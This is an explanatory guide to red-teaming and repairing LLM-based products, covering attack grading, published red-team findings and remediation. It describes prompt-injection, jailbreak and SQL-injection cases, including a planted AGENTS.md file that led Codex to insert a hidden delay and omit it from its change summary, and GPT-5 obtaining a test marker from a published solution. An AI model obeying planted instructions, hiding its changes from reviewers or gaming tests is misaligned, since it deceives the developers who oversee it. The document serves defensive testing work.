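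Several of the models Cisco tested are out of date. Anthropic has replaced Opus 4.5 and 4.6 with Opus 5, and Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 with Sonnet 5. OpenAI has replaced GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.6 and then GPT-6 Astra, and Google has followed Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 4 Argon. The percentages no longer describe the best models, but the reason for testing whole conversations still applies.

For A8, it is better for the retailer to count each conversation as one attempt than each message, because customers can keep talking. The testers should set a limit, such as 20 messages per conversation, and count an attempt as a success if the assistant offers the false discount at any point. Sixty messages in six conversations would then count as six attempts.

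### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

The best proof that an attack succeeded is found outside the model's reply, because the reply may not match what the tools did. Examples are a changed address in the order system or a planted marker that appears on the testers' server.

A marker proves that an attack worked only if there is no other way to get it. In one cybersecurity test by CAISI, GPT-5 searched the internet, found a published solution that contained the hidden text and submitted it. The retailer's testers should therefore invent a new marker for each exercise and keep it out of shared documents. They should also keep it out of their own prompts, because an assistant may repeat the marker while refusing the request.

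The 2026 study *Agentic Security* used a program that counted a response as a successful jailbreak if it contained a harmful phrase. The program reported a large number of successes, but most were refusals that quoted the phrase.

Such mistakes have a large effect when real successes are rare. Let π be the share of attempts that really succeed, η the chance that the grader flags a real success, and φ the chance that it flags a harmless reply. The share of flagged replies that are real successes is

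πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ)

*Agentic Security* puts η at roughly 0.9 and φ at roughly 0.3 for simple graders that look for certain words. Suppose the retailer makes 1,000 attempts on A8, and 20 succeed. Such a grader flags 18 of these, along with about 294 harmless replies. The reported success rate is 31% when the true rate is 2%, and only about 6% of the flagged replies are real successes.

A grader can also miss successful attacks. If it catches only half of them, 300 attempts with nothing flagged provide about as much evidence as 150 attempts with a perfect grader, and the upper bound on the success rate doubles from 1% to 2%.

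Many testers use a second model as a judge, and each judge has its own threshold. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) includes three methods. One counts any reply that contains none of 37 refusal phrases as a success, so a meaningless reply could count. In another, a model rates harm from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or higher counts as a success. In the third, a model gives five safety scores from 0 to 10, and the attack succeeds if their average is below 5. The same reply could count as a success under one method and a failure under another, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how success was defined.

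Automated graders are also less accurate on some kinds of attack than others. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) gives each success rate a margin of error based on how often the grader is wrong about that kind of attack. If the grader is right 90% of the time, the margin is ten percentage points in each direction, far too wide to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 5%. The margin depended mostly on the type of attack and hardly at all on the model under test.

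An automated attacker may learn to exploit flaws in the grader. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attack program raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which proved nothing about the defence. The researchers therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

The retailer can do the same for A8 if there are few successes. The testers first write down exactly what counts as a success, for instance "the reply offers this customer a price below the one on the website". They then read every conversation the grader flagged and a random sample of the rest, to estimate how many successes the grader missed. Two people should grade some of the conversations separately, and if they often disagree, the definition of success is too vague.

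### Recording a result so that someone can repeat it

A developer who can't repeat an attack will find it hard to repair the flaw and may doubt that it exists. During the exercise, the testers should save the details needed to repeat each attack, because they can't recover some of them later.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact model version and the date | The provider may change the model without changing its name. |
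| Settings, such as whether reasoning is on | Turning reasoning on cut Grok's multi-turn rate in Cisco's test by about 45 percentage points. |
| The full input, including instructions, history and retrieved text | The chat window shows only part of what the model read. |
| Every reply, tool request and tool result | A developer can replay a tool request without the model. |
| The account used and the state of the test orders | A refund may fail only because an earlier attempt already made it. |
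| All attempts, including the failures | Nobody can calculate a success rate from the successes alone. |
| The grading rule and the version of any grader | A new threshold can change the rate when the model hasn't changed. |
| What the testers knew, and how long they spent | A clean result covers only that knowledge and effort. |

If an attack works only sometimes, the testers should report how often it succeeded, such as "6 of 20 attempts in new conversations". Each attempt should start in a new conversation because earlier attempts left in the model's input could change the result.

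Testers also need to make new attempts with the attack they choose to report. Suppose a tester tries 500 prompts twice each and picks one that worked both times. The attack may be reliable, or it may have worked by chance, since a prompt that works one time in ten will succeed on both attempts about 1% of the time. Twenty new attempts would usually show which it is, and the first two shouldn't count towards the success rate.

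## What published exercises find most often

Four teams have published enough for the retailer to compare its results with theirs: Microsoft's AI red team, Mandiant, NVIDIA's AI red team and Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests. None of them gives the share of products in which a particular assumption proved false, which would be the most useful figure.

### What each team tested

Microsoft's red team has the best-documented history. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that it ran more than 80 operations on over 100 products from 2021 to October 2024. Some of these products were models with no application around them, and the team spent a growing share of its effort on harmful content, so the total is not a count of security tests. Of the five cases the paper describes in detail, only the one on a video-processing product involved a security flaw in ordinary software. The others were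 a jailbreak, an automated phone scam, a chatbot's replies to a distressed user and gender bias in generated pictures.

Mandiant describes assessments it carried out for clients during 2025, but doesn't say how many. Besides chatbots and agents, it tested a system that sorts customers' emails by mood and an internal server that gives models access to tools. It reports that most organisations use other companies' models, either unchanged or connected to their own documents and tools, and few train their own. Its experience is therefore fairly relevant to the retailer.

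NVIDIA has assessed "dozens" of applications before they went into use. It calls its three main findings the most common and the most serious, but gives no figures for either. TechTarget's *Nvidia AI security architect discusses top threats to LLMs* (2024) reports that Richard Harang, NVIDIA's principal AI security architect, named indirect prompt injection and insecure plugins (add-ons that let a model use other software) as two of the biggest problems.

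Cobalt has by far the largest dataset. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyses more than 16,500 of Cobalt's penetration tests, carried out over five years at nearly 3,000 organisations. The dataset covers every kind of system that Cobalt tests, and neither company's summary gives the number of tests on systems with a language model.

### Cobalt's figures

Cobalt's testers rated 32% of their findings in AI and language-model tests as high risk, compared with 12% across all tests. Customers had resolved 38% of those high-risk AI findings, up from 21% a year earlier. This was still the lowest rate for any type of test, and the rate for APIs was 77.3%, according to Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026).

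The 32% is a share of findings, so it doesn't mean that a third of AI products have a serious flaw. That share also depends on how many minor flaws the testers write down. Suppose an old web application and a new assistant each have three serious flaws, but the application also has 22 trivial ones, such as missing security settings, and the assistant has six. The high-risk share is 12% for the application and 33% for the assistant, although an attacker can exploit three serious flaws in each.

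Cobalt has also published two breakdowns by type of flaw. The 2024 figures come from Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025).

| Type of flaw | Share of AI findings, 2024 | Share of AI findings, 2026 data | Share of that type rated high risk, 2026 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 19.4% | Not given | Not given |
| Improper output handling | 14.5% | 10.2% | 24.4% |
| Prompt injection | 11.5% | 37.6% | 34.4% |
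| Stored cross-site scripting | 9.7% | Not given | Not given |
| Overloading the model | 5.5% | Not given | Not given |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 4.2% | 6.2% | 28% |
| Overreliance on the model's answers | 2.4% | Not given | Not given |
| Excessive agency | Not given | 4% | 37.5% |
| Insecure plugins and model theft | Not given | 0.5% | 50% |

Cobalt labels the last column only as severity. The figures are probably the share of each row's findings that are high-risk, because their weighted average is 32%, the same as the overall share of high-risk AI findings.

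Prompt injection appears to have more than tripled. The rise may be real, or testers may have become better at looking for it. SQL injection no longer appears in the 2026 breakdown, almost certainly because the breakdown lists only flaws specific to AI. Those account for about 58% of the findings, and the rest could include SQL injection. Cobalt warns that a web application with a language model is still open to it.

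Both breakdowns may also rest on few findings. Cobalt doesn't give the totals, but its percentages are only possible with at least 165 findings in the 2024 breakdown and 402 in the 2026 one. If the true totals were this small, the 19.4% for SQL injection would be 32 findings, which could all come from a few badly written applications. The 50% for insecure plugins and model theft, which Cobalt calls "catastrophic when they land", would be one finding out of two.

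### Which assumptions fail for several teams

The table below matches the published findings to the retailer's register. A dash means the team has not clearly described such a failure, which is not evidence that the products it tested were safe. "Unclear" means the team reports something similar in too little detail to classify.

| Assumption | Microsoft | Mandiant | NVIDIA | Cobalt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
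| A1: the history is genuine | – | Yes: banking chatbot | – | – |
| A2: text the model reads cannot direct the product | Yes: hidden instructions in documents | Yes: one-pixel image, altered profile | Yes: outside text in retrieval | Unclear: direct and indirect injection counted together |
| A3: what the model passes to old code is safe | Yes: generated script | Yes: SQL injection in order lookups | Yes: model-written code | Yes: improper output handling |
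| A4: output is inert when displayed or logged | – | Yes: log summary | Yes: images and links | Yes: improper output handling |
| A5: older components can be reached only as intended | Yes: video converter | Yes: exposed banking endpoint | – | Unclear: route to the ordinary flaws not given |
| A6: the assistant can do only what its user may do | Unclear: private data taken, user's rights not given | Yes: company-device rule | Yes: document permissions | Yes: financial analysis tool |
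| A7: no secrets and no route out | Yes: private data extracted | Yes: key to service tickets | Yes: secrets readable by agents | Unclear: data shown in replies |
| A8: the guardrails hold | Yes: text placed over a picture | – | Yes: prompt-based guardrails | Yes: tutor for students |

Cobalt's testers got a tutoring chatbot to discuss human reproduction with students, although it was set up to give only age-appropriate answers. In a financial analysis tool, the model refused direct requests for restricted data but provided it when a tester worked up to the request in small steps.

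All four teams report failures of A3, more than for any other assumption. Three clearly report failures of A2, and the fourth, Cobalt, finds prompt injection more often than any other AI flaw it lists. *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities*, from Kroll, another testing firm, says that the firm's assessments "frequently discovered" prompt injection, but gives no number. For each of A4, A6, A7 and A8, three teams clearly report failures. These failures appear in products from many companies, so the retailer has good reason to test for all of them.

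Only Mandiant reports a forged conversation history. The flaw may be rare, because many products keep the conversation on the server, or other teams may not look for it. It isn't among the ten headings in OWASP's current list of risks, which testers often work from. Cobalt uses an OWASP list as its minimum for testing, and some of its testers contribute to OWASP's AI projects. Teams may therefore agree partly because they look for the same flaws under the same names.

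### Who gets tested and who does the rating

Companies that pay Mandiant or Cobalt for a test may be more careful than average, or they may order it because they already suspect a problem, so it's hard to say whether their products are better or worse than others. In Cobalt's 2025 survey, a third of organisations did not regularly test their generative AI products, and untested products appear in none of these datasets. NVIDIA reviews systems before release, so many of the flaws it found may never have been exposed to an attacker.

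Teams also choose which cases to publish. Readers learn more from an attack that passes through a log viewer and a headless browser than from another assistant with a shared password. A team may leave out a common flaw because it is well known or because the client objects. The cases in the table show that a failure is possible, but readers can't use them to estimate how often it happens.

A different problem with Cobalt's ratings is that its testers judge the severity of their own findings, and the company sells the tests. Cyentia's analysis gives some protection against arithmetic mistakes, but Cyentia uses results that Cobalt supplies and names Cobalt as its partner on the report. An analyst with a table of findings can't easily tell whether a prompt injection deserved its high rating, because that depends on what the assistant could do after the injection, which the tester may not have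 had time to find out.

The novelty of AI products could explain the ratio of 2.7 between the two high-risk shares. Cobalt argues that it can't, because the ratio has held for two years, but companies released new AI products in both years, and new code may have more serious flaws in any year. Some findings may also count towards both years' figures, because the earlier figure came from tests between 2022 and 2025 and the later one from five years of tests.

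The publications also differ on how many organisations the data covers. Cyentia gives nearly 3,000, while Cobalt's *5 Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) refers to "over 1,500 customers". Cyentia compares the 32% with all penetration tests, but Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) compares it with "every other asset class". These differences probably have little effect on the percentages, but readers shouldn't treat 16,500 as the sample size for the AI figures.

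Growth rates are even harder to interpret. HackerOne (2026), which runs a platform where outside researchers report flaws for rewards, received 92,194 valid reports between July 2025 and June 2026. It says valid AI reports rose by 222% in two years and those about improper output handling by 264%, but its summary doesn't include the number of either. Reports may have risen simply because more companies invited researchers to look. A year earlier, HackerOne (2025) announced that AI reports had risen by 210% while organisations' adoption of AI programmes had risen by 270%. If both figures cover the same programmes and period, the number of reports per programme fell by about 16%.

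### A comparison with recorded incidents

OWASP has assembled a dataset that doesn't depend on any one vendor's tests. For the 2026 edition of its list of ten main risks, it collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Automated classifiers sorted the 6,639 records that had enough detail (ReversingLabs, 2026). OWASP then combined this evidence with a vote by practitioners, which it gave three-quarters of the weight.

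The voters ranked prompt injection first. It would not have made the top ten based on recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP says this is because teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database.

This may be true of the most careful companies, but if defences were generally working, Cobalt's testers should find few prompt injections, and they find more of them than of any other AI flaw Cobalt lists. There are at least two other possible explanations. Vulnerability databases usually record flaws in a particular version of a program, whereas a weakness to prompt injection may belong to a company's own assistant, which has no public version number. People may also file an incident under the damage it caused. If a malicious review led to a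 refund, they might record that the assistant had too much power and not mention the review.

By contrast, excessive agency makes up only 4% of Cobalt's findings, but OWASP moved it from sixth place to third. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes it as one of the entries where the vote and the incidents agree most clearly. So the retailer shouldn't rank A6 below A2 just because testers report fewer failures of A6.

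The gap was widest for misinformation, which voters ranked near the bottom but which ranked near the top in the incidents. A wrong answer can do more damage when other software acts on it, for instance when an assistant misreads the returns policy and issues a refund. No attacker is involved, so a red team that only plays attackers could easily miss the error.

The incident records have their own biases. They omit attacks that nobody noticed, and the classifiers may have sorted some records wrongly. OWASP gave the data only a quarter of the weight, partly because one unusual year could distort it.

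### What a product exercise cannot see

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds* (2026) reports a survey that accompanies Cobalt's tests, in which organisations that had suffered an AI-related incident named the causes. One cause they named lies outside the product.

| Cause | Share of affected organisations |
|---|---|
| Shadow AI, meaning employees' use of unapproved AI tools | 44% |
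| Poisoned data or models | 41% |
| Improper output handling | 41% |
| Weaknesses in outside components | 35% |
| Prompt injection | 34% |

The percentages add up to 195%, so many organisations named more than one cause. They cover only the respondents who confirmed an incident, about one in five of the 450 people surveyed. Another 18% were unsure and 19% preferred not to answer, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report* (2026). The 44% therefore represents about 40 organisations and the 34% about 30. With a sample this small, each figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the order of the causes is uncertain.

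Some of the answers may also be guesses. The 41% for poisoning is surprisingly high, given Mandiant's observation that few organisations train models. Respondents may have counted malicious text in a retrieved document as poisoning. They may instead have named the danger that worried them, since 42% of respondents to Cobalt's 2025 survey listed the poisoning or theft of data and models among their main concerns.

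Even so, shadow AI plausibly causes many incidents, because it needs no attacker and no technical skill. Cobalt gives the example of a marketing manager who pastes confidential financial data into a public chatbot to get a summary. The data leaves the company even though the company's own products work as intended.

The retailer's exercise would not detect this, because the testers attack the chat assistant and the systems connected to it, not a public chatbot in an employee's browser. They might find an unapproved tool if a developer had connected it to the order system, but only because it would then be part of the product. An inventory of the company's computers wouldn't help much either. In *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* (Help Net Security, 2026), Joe Brinkley of Cobalt says that such inventories look for servers and network addresses, while the use of an outside AI service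 looks like normal web browsing.

Brinkley suggests searching network traffic and name-server logs for connections to AI services, and checking employees' computers for unapproved browser extensions. The retailer's security staff could do this without a red team. They would need a policy for handling the results, because an employee who uses an unapproved tool may have no approved one that does the job.

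Some other omissions are easier to correct because they come from the register, not the method. None of the retailer's eight entries covers an attacker who overloads the assistant or runs up its bill. Cobalt's testers overloaded a fraud-detection service by sending it many demanding requests, until legitimate users faced long delays or couldn't use it at all. OWASP moved this kind of attack from tenth place to sixth in 2026, partly because models that reason at length and call tools can turn one cheap request into a lot of expensive work. The retailer could add an assumption that no single customer can make the assistant exceed a set cost per hour and test it on the staging copy with a spending limit in place.

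## Repairing failures and correcting the threat model

Each finding can lead the retailer to change the product, the assumption register or both. A developer can easily fix the query and close the ticket but forget to update the register. The threat model then still contains the assumption that the attack disproved, and the next developer may rely on it.

### What a finding can mean

A finding may show that an assumption is false and needs replacing. Assumption A3, for example, is that the values the model passes to old code are safe for that code. Nobody can make this reliably true, so the retailer has to change the old code so that it no longer depends on safe values, and then replace A3 with a new assumption about the code.

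An assumption can also be true when nothing enforces it. Suppose the order system still has an address for a discontinued mobile app, and this address accepts requests without a login. The testers can't reach it from the internet, so A5 holds, but only because of a default setting at the hosting company. Somebody could change that setting without knowing that A5 depends on it. The wording of A5 can stay, but the retailer should remove the address and record which control enforces A5.

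Some attacks succeed without contradicting any assumption in the register. For example, if a tester with a support login collects customers' addresses from the conversation logs, all eight assumptions may still be true. The team should then add a new entry and check whether it overlooked staff anywhere else.

Finally, the retailer may knowingly accept a failure. It is most likely to do so for A2, the assumption that text the model reads cannot direct the product, because no available repair makes that assumption true. The register should record who accepted the failure, what limits the harm and when the retailer would reconsider the decision. For instance, the retailer might accept A2's failure only while the chat service withholds the refund and address tools whenever the model's input contains a review.

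### A complete finding for A3

The finding below uses the invented retailer's order lookup.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | A3: what the model passes to old code is safe for that code. The threat model relied on this to rule out SQL injection through the assistant. |
| Evidence | On the staging copy, the stand-in program sent the lookup a value containing SQL. In 5 of 5 attempts, the lookup returned the made-up order from the second test account, including its marker. A tester with an ordinary account got the real model to pass on the same value in 7 of 20 new conversations. |
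| Harm | The shared account can read and change every order, so an attacker might do both. |
| Cause | The lookup joins pieces of text to make its query. Only the code behind the order page checks for digits, and the chat service bypasses that code. |
| Repair | The same day, add the digit check to the chat service. Within a week, use parameterised queries for all three tools and give the lookup its own account, which can only read orders. |
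| Retest | Repeat the original attack and several variations through each tool, first with the stand-in and then with the model. Check again after the overnight jobs. Confirm that ordinary lookups, refunds and address changes still work. |
| New wording | "Someone who fully controls the model's tool requests cannot make the order database run a command that its programmers did not write." |
| Responsible person | The lead programmer of the order system |

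The success rate of 5 out of 5 shows the programmer that the lookup has a flaw, and the rate of 7 out of 20 shows managers that a customer could exploit it. The cause explains which code was faulty and why the assumption was wrong. A programmer who didn't know why the assumption was wrong might repair the lookup but leave the refund and address tools unchanged, though they may have been relying on the same check.

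The new wording no longer depends on what the model sends. It doesn't cover A6, which the team has to test separately.

The retest includes ordinary tasks because a repair can stop an attack by breaking the product. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in LlamaIndex, where a model wrote SQL and the product ran it. An attacker could create files on the machine by using a command that attaches another database. A coding agent tried to repair this by blocking dangerous keywords, but its filter also rejected harmless queries that contained the word "attach". LlamaIndex's developers instead used a feature of the database engine that blocks the action itself and still allows ordinary reads.

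Ma and colleagues tried 20 combinations of repair tool and model on 41 flaws that an attacker can exploit only through a language model. On average, the combinations repaired 25.8% of the flaws they attempted, and the best repaired about 54%. Depending on the tool, 27% to 44% of the failed attempts kept the product working but left an attack open. Another 11% to 25% stopped the attacks but broke something useful. Newer models may do better, but a retailer that asks a coding agent to write its repair should test both that the repair stops the attacks and that the product still works.

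### A dispute about a coding agent

People can agree on what a test showed but disagree about whether it breaks the threat model. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes such a disagreement with OpenAI over its coding agent, Codex.

Codex reads a project file called AGENTS.md and trusts the instructions and coding conventions in it. NVIDIA's red team wrote a malicious dependency (an outside library that a project uses). When Codex built a test project, the library ran and wrote its own AGENTS.md. The developer had asked only for a new greeting, but the file contained instructions to add a five-minute delay to the program and not to disclose it. Codex added the delay, along with a comment instructing AI summarisers not to mention it, and the summary of the change omitted the delay.

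NVIDIA reported the attack on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked how much risk it added beyond an ordinary compromised dependency, and whether a reviewer would see the delay in the diff, the line-by-line record of changes. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond what compromised dependencies and existing model APIs already allowed, and said it planned no changes.

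NVIDIA calls this "a fair assessment", because the attacker must already be able to run code in Codex's build environment. But it argues that malicious libraries, already a known risk, can now redirect the agent too. It had also told OpenAI that attackers could use AI to adapt their attacks and that reviewing diffs by hand has limits.

How much NVIDIA's attack changes the threat model depends on which assumption the team relies on. The assumption that a malicious library cannot alter the program was false before anyone used a coding agent, so the attack changes little for a team that relies on it. But if reviewers assume that the agent's summary mentions every important change, the attack shows that they are wrong. OpenAI could reasonably accept the finding as part of a known risk, while a company that uses Codex might have no entry about summaries in its own register.

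Such a company can act without waiting for OpenAI. NVIDIA suggests pinning each library to an exact version, protecting AGENTS.md from unexpected edits and setting up alerts for suspicious changes. It also suggests having security agents audit the code, since people may not keep up with the volume. But an auditing agent would read the same misleading comment, so the company should test whether the comment fools that agent too.

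OpenAI later changed its position on AGENTS.md. According to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, researchers demonstrated persistent prompt injection in Codex through writable AGENTS.md files. OpenAI then hardened its repository workflows and documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. This finding was separate from NVIDIA's, and there is no evidence that NVIDIA's report prompted the change.

### Repairing the model or the system

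A repair can change the model's behaviour, for example by instructing it to send only five-digit order numbers, or change the system, for example by using a parameterised query. For A3, the parameterised query is clearly better because it is more reliable and doesn't limit what customers can do.

A behavioural repair may block one route of attack and miss another. In another NVIDIA test, the coding agent Cursor's guardrails blocked a command planted in a bug report. But Cursor installed a malicious package from a proposed code change, and the package ran a hidden program. NVIDIA recommends designing a product as if prompt injection will happen. For example, running the agent in an isolated machine would limit the damage from either attack.

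System repairs can make an agent much less useful, though. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared their retraining method with CaMeL, a system repair. In CaMeL, one model plans the work from the user's request alone. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The researchers tested both methods on a small model, Qwen3-4B, with five fixed attacks.

| Defence | Attack success rate | User's task finished under attack | Ordinary tasks finished |
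|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.29% | 44.48% | 61.86% |
| CaMeL | 1.71% | 37.05% | 57.73% |
| PIPETTE | 0.48% | 57.86% | 64.95% |

The retrained model did better on every measure. But He and colleagues were testing their own defence, PIPETTE, and this comparison used fixed attacks, which are an easy test for a defence that depends on the model's behaviour. In a test where attackers could rewrite their text repeatedly, He and colleagues compared PIPETTE with other trained defences but not with CaMeL. The results are a good argument for retraining where a fixed plan would be too restrictive, but they don't show that retraining can replace limits on access.

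A retailer that rents its model may not be able to retrain it this way, so its behavioural repairs will mostly be instructions and filters. It needs these for failures such as bad advice, where code can't define the limit. Code can still enforce parts of A8. For example, the chat service could check any price in a reply against the price list before the customer sees the reply, although this check would miss a discount promised in words.

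### Why counting attacks misleads

The experiments by He and colleagues show why the number of attacks used to strengthen an assistant is a poor measure of how strong it becomes. The retailer would therefore learn little about its assistant's strength if a testing company said it had found thousands of successful attacks and used them all.

Two automated tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, attacked two small models on 560 practice tasks. The researchers then retrained copies of the models on each tool's successful attacks, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for finishing the user's task without obeying the attack. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to copy what the original model had done when there was no attack. The researchers tested each copy against three unfamiliar attacks on 40 different tasks and recorded its worst result.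 They repeated the process with attacks collected by PIPETTE.

| Model and measure | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: working attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Tasks hijacked after reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Tasks hijacked after fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama-8B: working attacks collected | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
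| Tasks hijacked after reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Tasks hijacked after fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith's larger collections gave a weaker defence than RL-Hammer's in three of the four tests, but this evidence is limited. In three of the tests, including the exception, the two tools were only one or two tasks apart. In the other test the gap was eight tasks, which would still arise by chance about one time in ten if the two copies were equally resistant. On Llama-8B, the two collections were also almost the same size.

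PIPETTE's collection was the largest for both models and gave the strongest defence in all four tests, so a large collection isn't harmful in itself. The defence was probably stronger because PIPETTE rewards variety in the collection.

To measure how varied the attacks were, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each one redirected the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. They grouped similar descriptions into techniques, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. Another model then scored, from 0 to 1, how well these techniques explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20, while the score for PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. They haven't checked these scores against human judgement, and they don't claim that lack of variety is the only cause of the weaker defences.

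The retailer should therefore group successful attacks by cause. A report might list 400 SQL strings that work through the order lookup, but one parameterised query would stop them all. Three attacks that separately exploit the lookup, the nightly report and the refund spreadsheet would need three repairs. The cause of a successful prompt injection is harder to identify, so the retailer can count distinct techniques instead. *AutoPI* (2026) likewise treats the number of working techniques and the success rate as separate measures. Help Net Security suggests also asking a vendor how well the agent resisted hundreds of attempts and how often it still finished its job.

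The last question matters because an agent that does very little is hard to hijack. Llama-8B completed 39 of 97 ordinary tasks before it was fine-tuned on RL-Hammer's attacks, and only 15 afterward.

### Attacking the repaired product

After a repair, testers who know what has changed need to attack the system again. Bullwinkel and colleagues call repeated rounds of red-teaming and repair "break-fix cycles", and Microsoft used them to make its Phi-3 models safer. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that repairs can introduce new risks. In the A3 finding, for example, the lookup's new account needs a password, and the repair would break A7 if the developers stored that password where the assistant can read it.

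In a conventional exercise, the red team may finish its attacks before the developers see any results. In purple-teaming, attackers (red) and defenders (blue) work together throughout. For example, a tester can send a hostile value while the programmer watches the database log, and they can change the query and try again within the hour. The retailer's security staff can also check whether the attack set off an alert, and add one if it didn't. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that continual attack and defence may raise the cost of attacks more than a single round of red-teaming does.

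When testers and staff work together, the test doesn't show whether staff would notice an unannounced attack, and testers who helped design a repair may share its designer's blind spots. A tester who wasn't involved should make the final attempts to defeat the repair.

PIPETTE runs only one round of attacking the original model and then retraining it. The PIPETTE paper acknowledges that this can't reveal weaknesses that appear only in the retrained model. It also says a second round would probably be hard to start, because the attacking tool might succeed too rarely to learn from its results.

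The retailer needs a basis for deciding when to stop testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the aim of security work as making an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. A false discount on one kettle may not justify a third round of testing, but a copy of the whole order database is worth a great deal to a thief, so the retailer should test A3 and A6 for longer.

### Which changes should trigger a retest

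A passed test applies to the product as it was that day. The retailer can decide in advance which changes reopen which entries.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The model's version | A2 and A8, and whether hostile values still get through the conversation (A3 and A4) |
| A tool, or its description | A2, A3, A6 and A7 for that tool |
| A source of documents or other data | Who can write to it (A2), who may read it (A6) and where its text ends up (A4) |
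| A permission or account | A6 and A7 |
| The order system, image converter or an outside library | A3, A5 and any repair in the changed code |
| The standing instructions or a filter | A8 and ordinary tasks |

The team doesn't need to repeat tests that used the stand-in program for a new model version, unless the surrounding code has changed too. The team can add those tests to the automatic checks that run whenever a programmer changes the code. Ma and colleagues tested repairs in a similar way, by replaying fixed malicious output without calling a live model.

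Some changes happen without a decision that would trigger a retest. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) name refreshed retrieval indexes and gradual changes in configuration or user input as causes of drift. They argue that companies should expect security failures during normal operation and monitor for them after release. The retailer could record the source of every retrieved document and raise an alert when a tool result contains an unexpected field. It should also set a date for a full retest, because attackers' methods improve even if the product stays the same.

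### Why repairs stall

Cobalt's customers had resolved only 38% of their high-risk AI findings. Help Net Security attributes the low rate to a shortage of people who understand both security and AI, immature processes around new products, and repairs that depend on the model's vendor.

Cobalt's technology chief puts much of the blame on flaws in the models, which security staff "often cannot fix directly". This is true of much prompt injection, though it can become an excuse for not repairing other failures. A2 and A8 in the register depend heavily on the model, but the retailer can repair most of the others in its own code.

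Those repairs may still be slow. Ma and colleagues found that, in software built around language models, correct repairs changed a median of 43 lines for flaws that involve a model and 14 lines for other flaws. The programmer who wrote the retailer's lookup may also have left, and if the old system has no automatic tests, nobody will know what a new query might break. The team that built the assistant may consider the order system somebody else's responsibility.

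The time companies take to close these findings nearly doubled in a year. Cobalt interprets this as progress, saying that companies used to fix only the easy flaws and have now begun on those that need architectural changes or a vendor's help. This is plausible, since the share of findings resolved also rose. The average closing time excludes findings that are still open, so a company that never attempts a hard repair can look fast. In an earlier analysis, Cobalt found that AI findings had the shortest average closing time of any type of test, 19 days, but a very low resolution rate.

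Managers may not know that repairs are late. More than half of the security leaders in Cobalt's survey said their company consistently met its repair deadlines, but only about one in seven practitioners agreed. Joe Brinkley of Cobalt says that leaders see a compliance score while engineers face a backlog of alerts, many of which may not be exploitable. A finding with a working attack and a named owner is easier to prioritise. Cobalt reports that organisations that focus on verified, exploitable flaws are 4.5 times more likely to meet their deadlines, though this may be because well-run organisations do both.

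When only the vendor can repair a flaw, the retailer should send the vendor a reproducible finding and ask for a repair date. Until the flaw is repaired, the retailer can withdraw the affected tool, restrict what the tool can do, or switch to another model after testing that model too. If the retailer keeps the feature, it should record the risk in the register as accepted, with an expiry date. The vendor may decline to change anything, as OpenAI did at first, and the retailer would then have to decide whether the feature is worth the risk.
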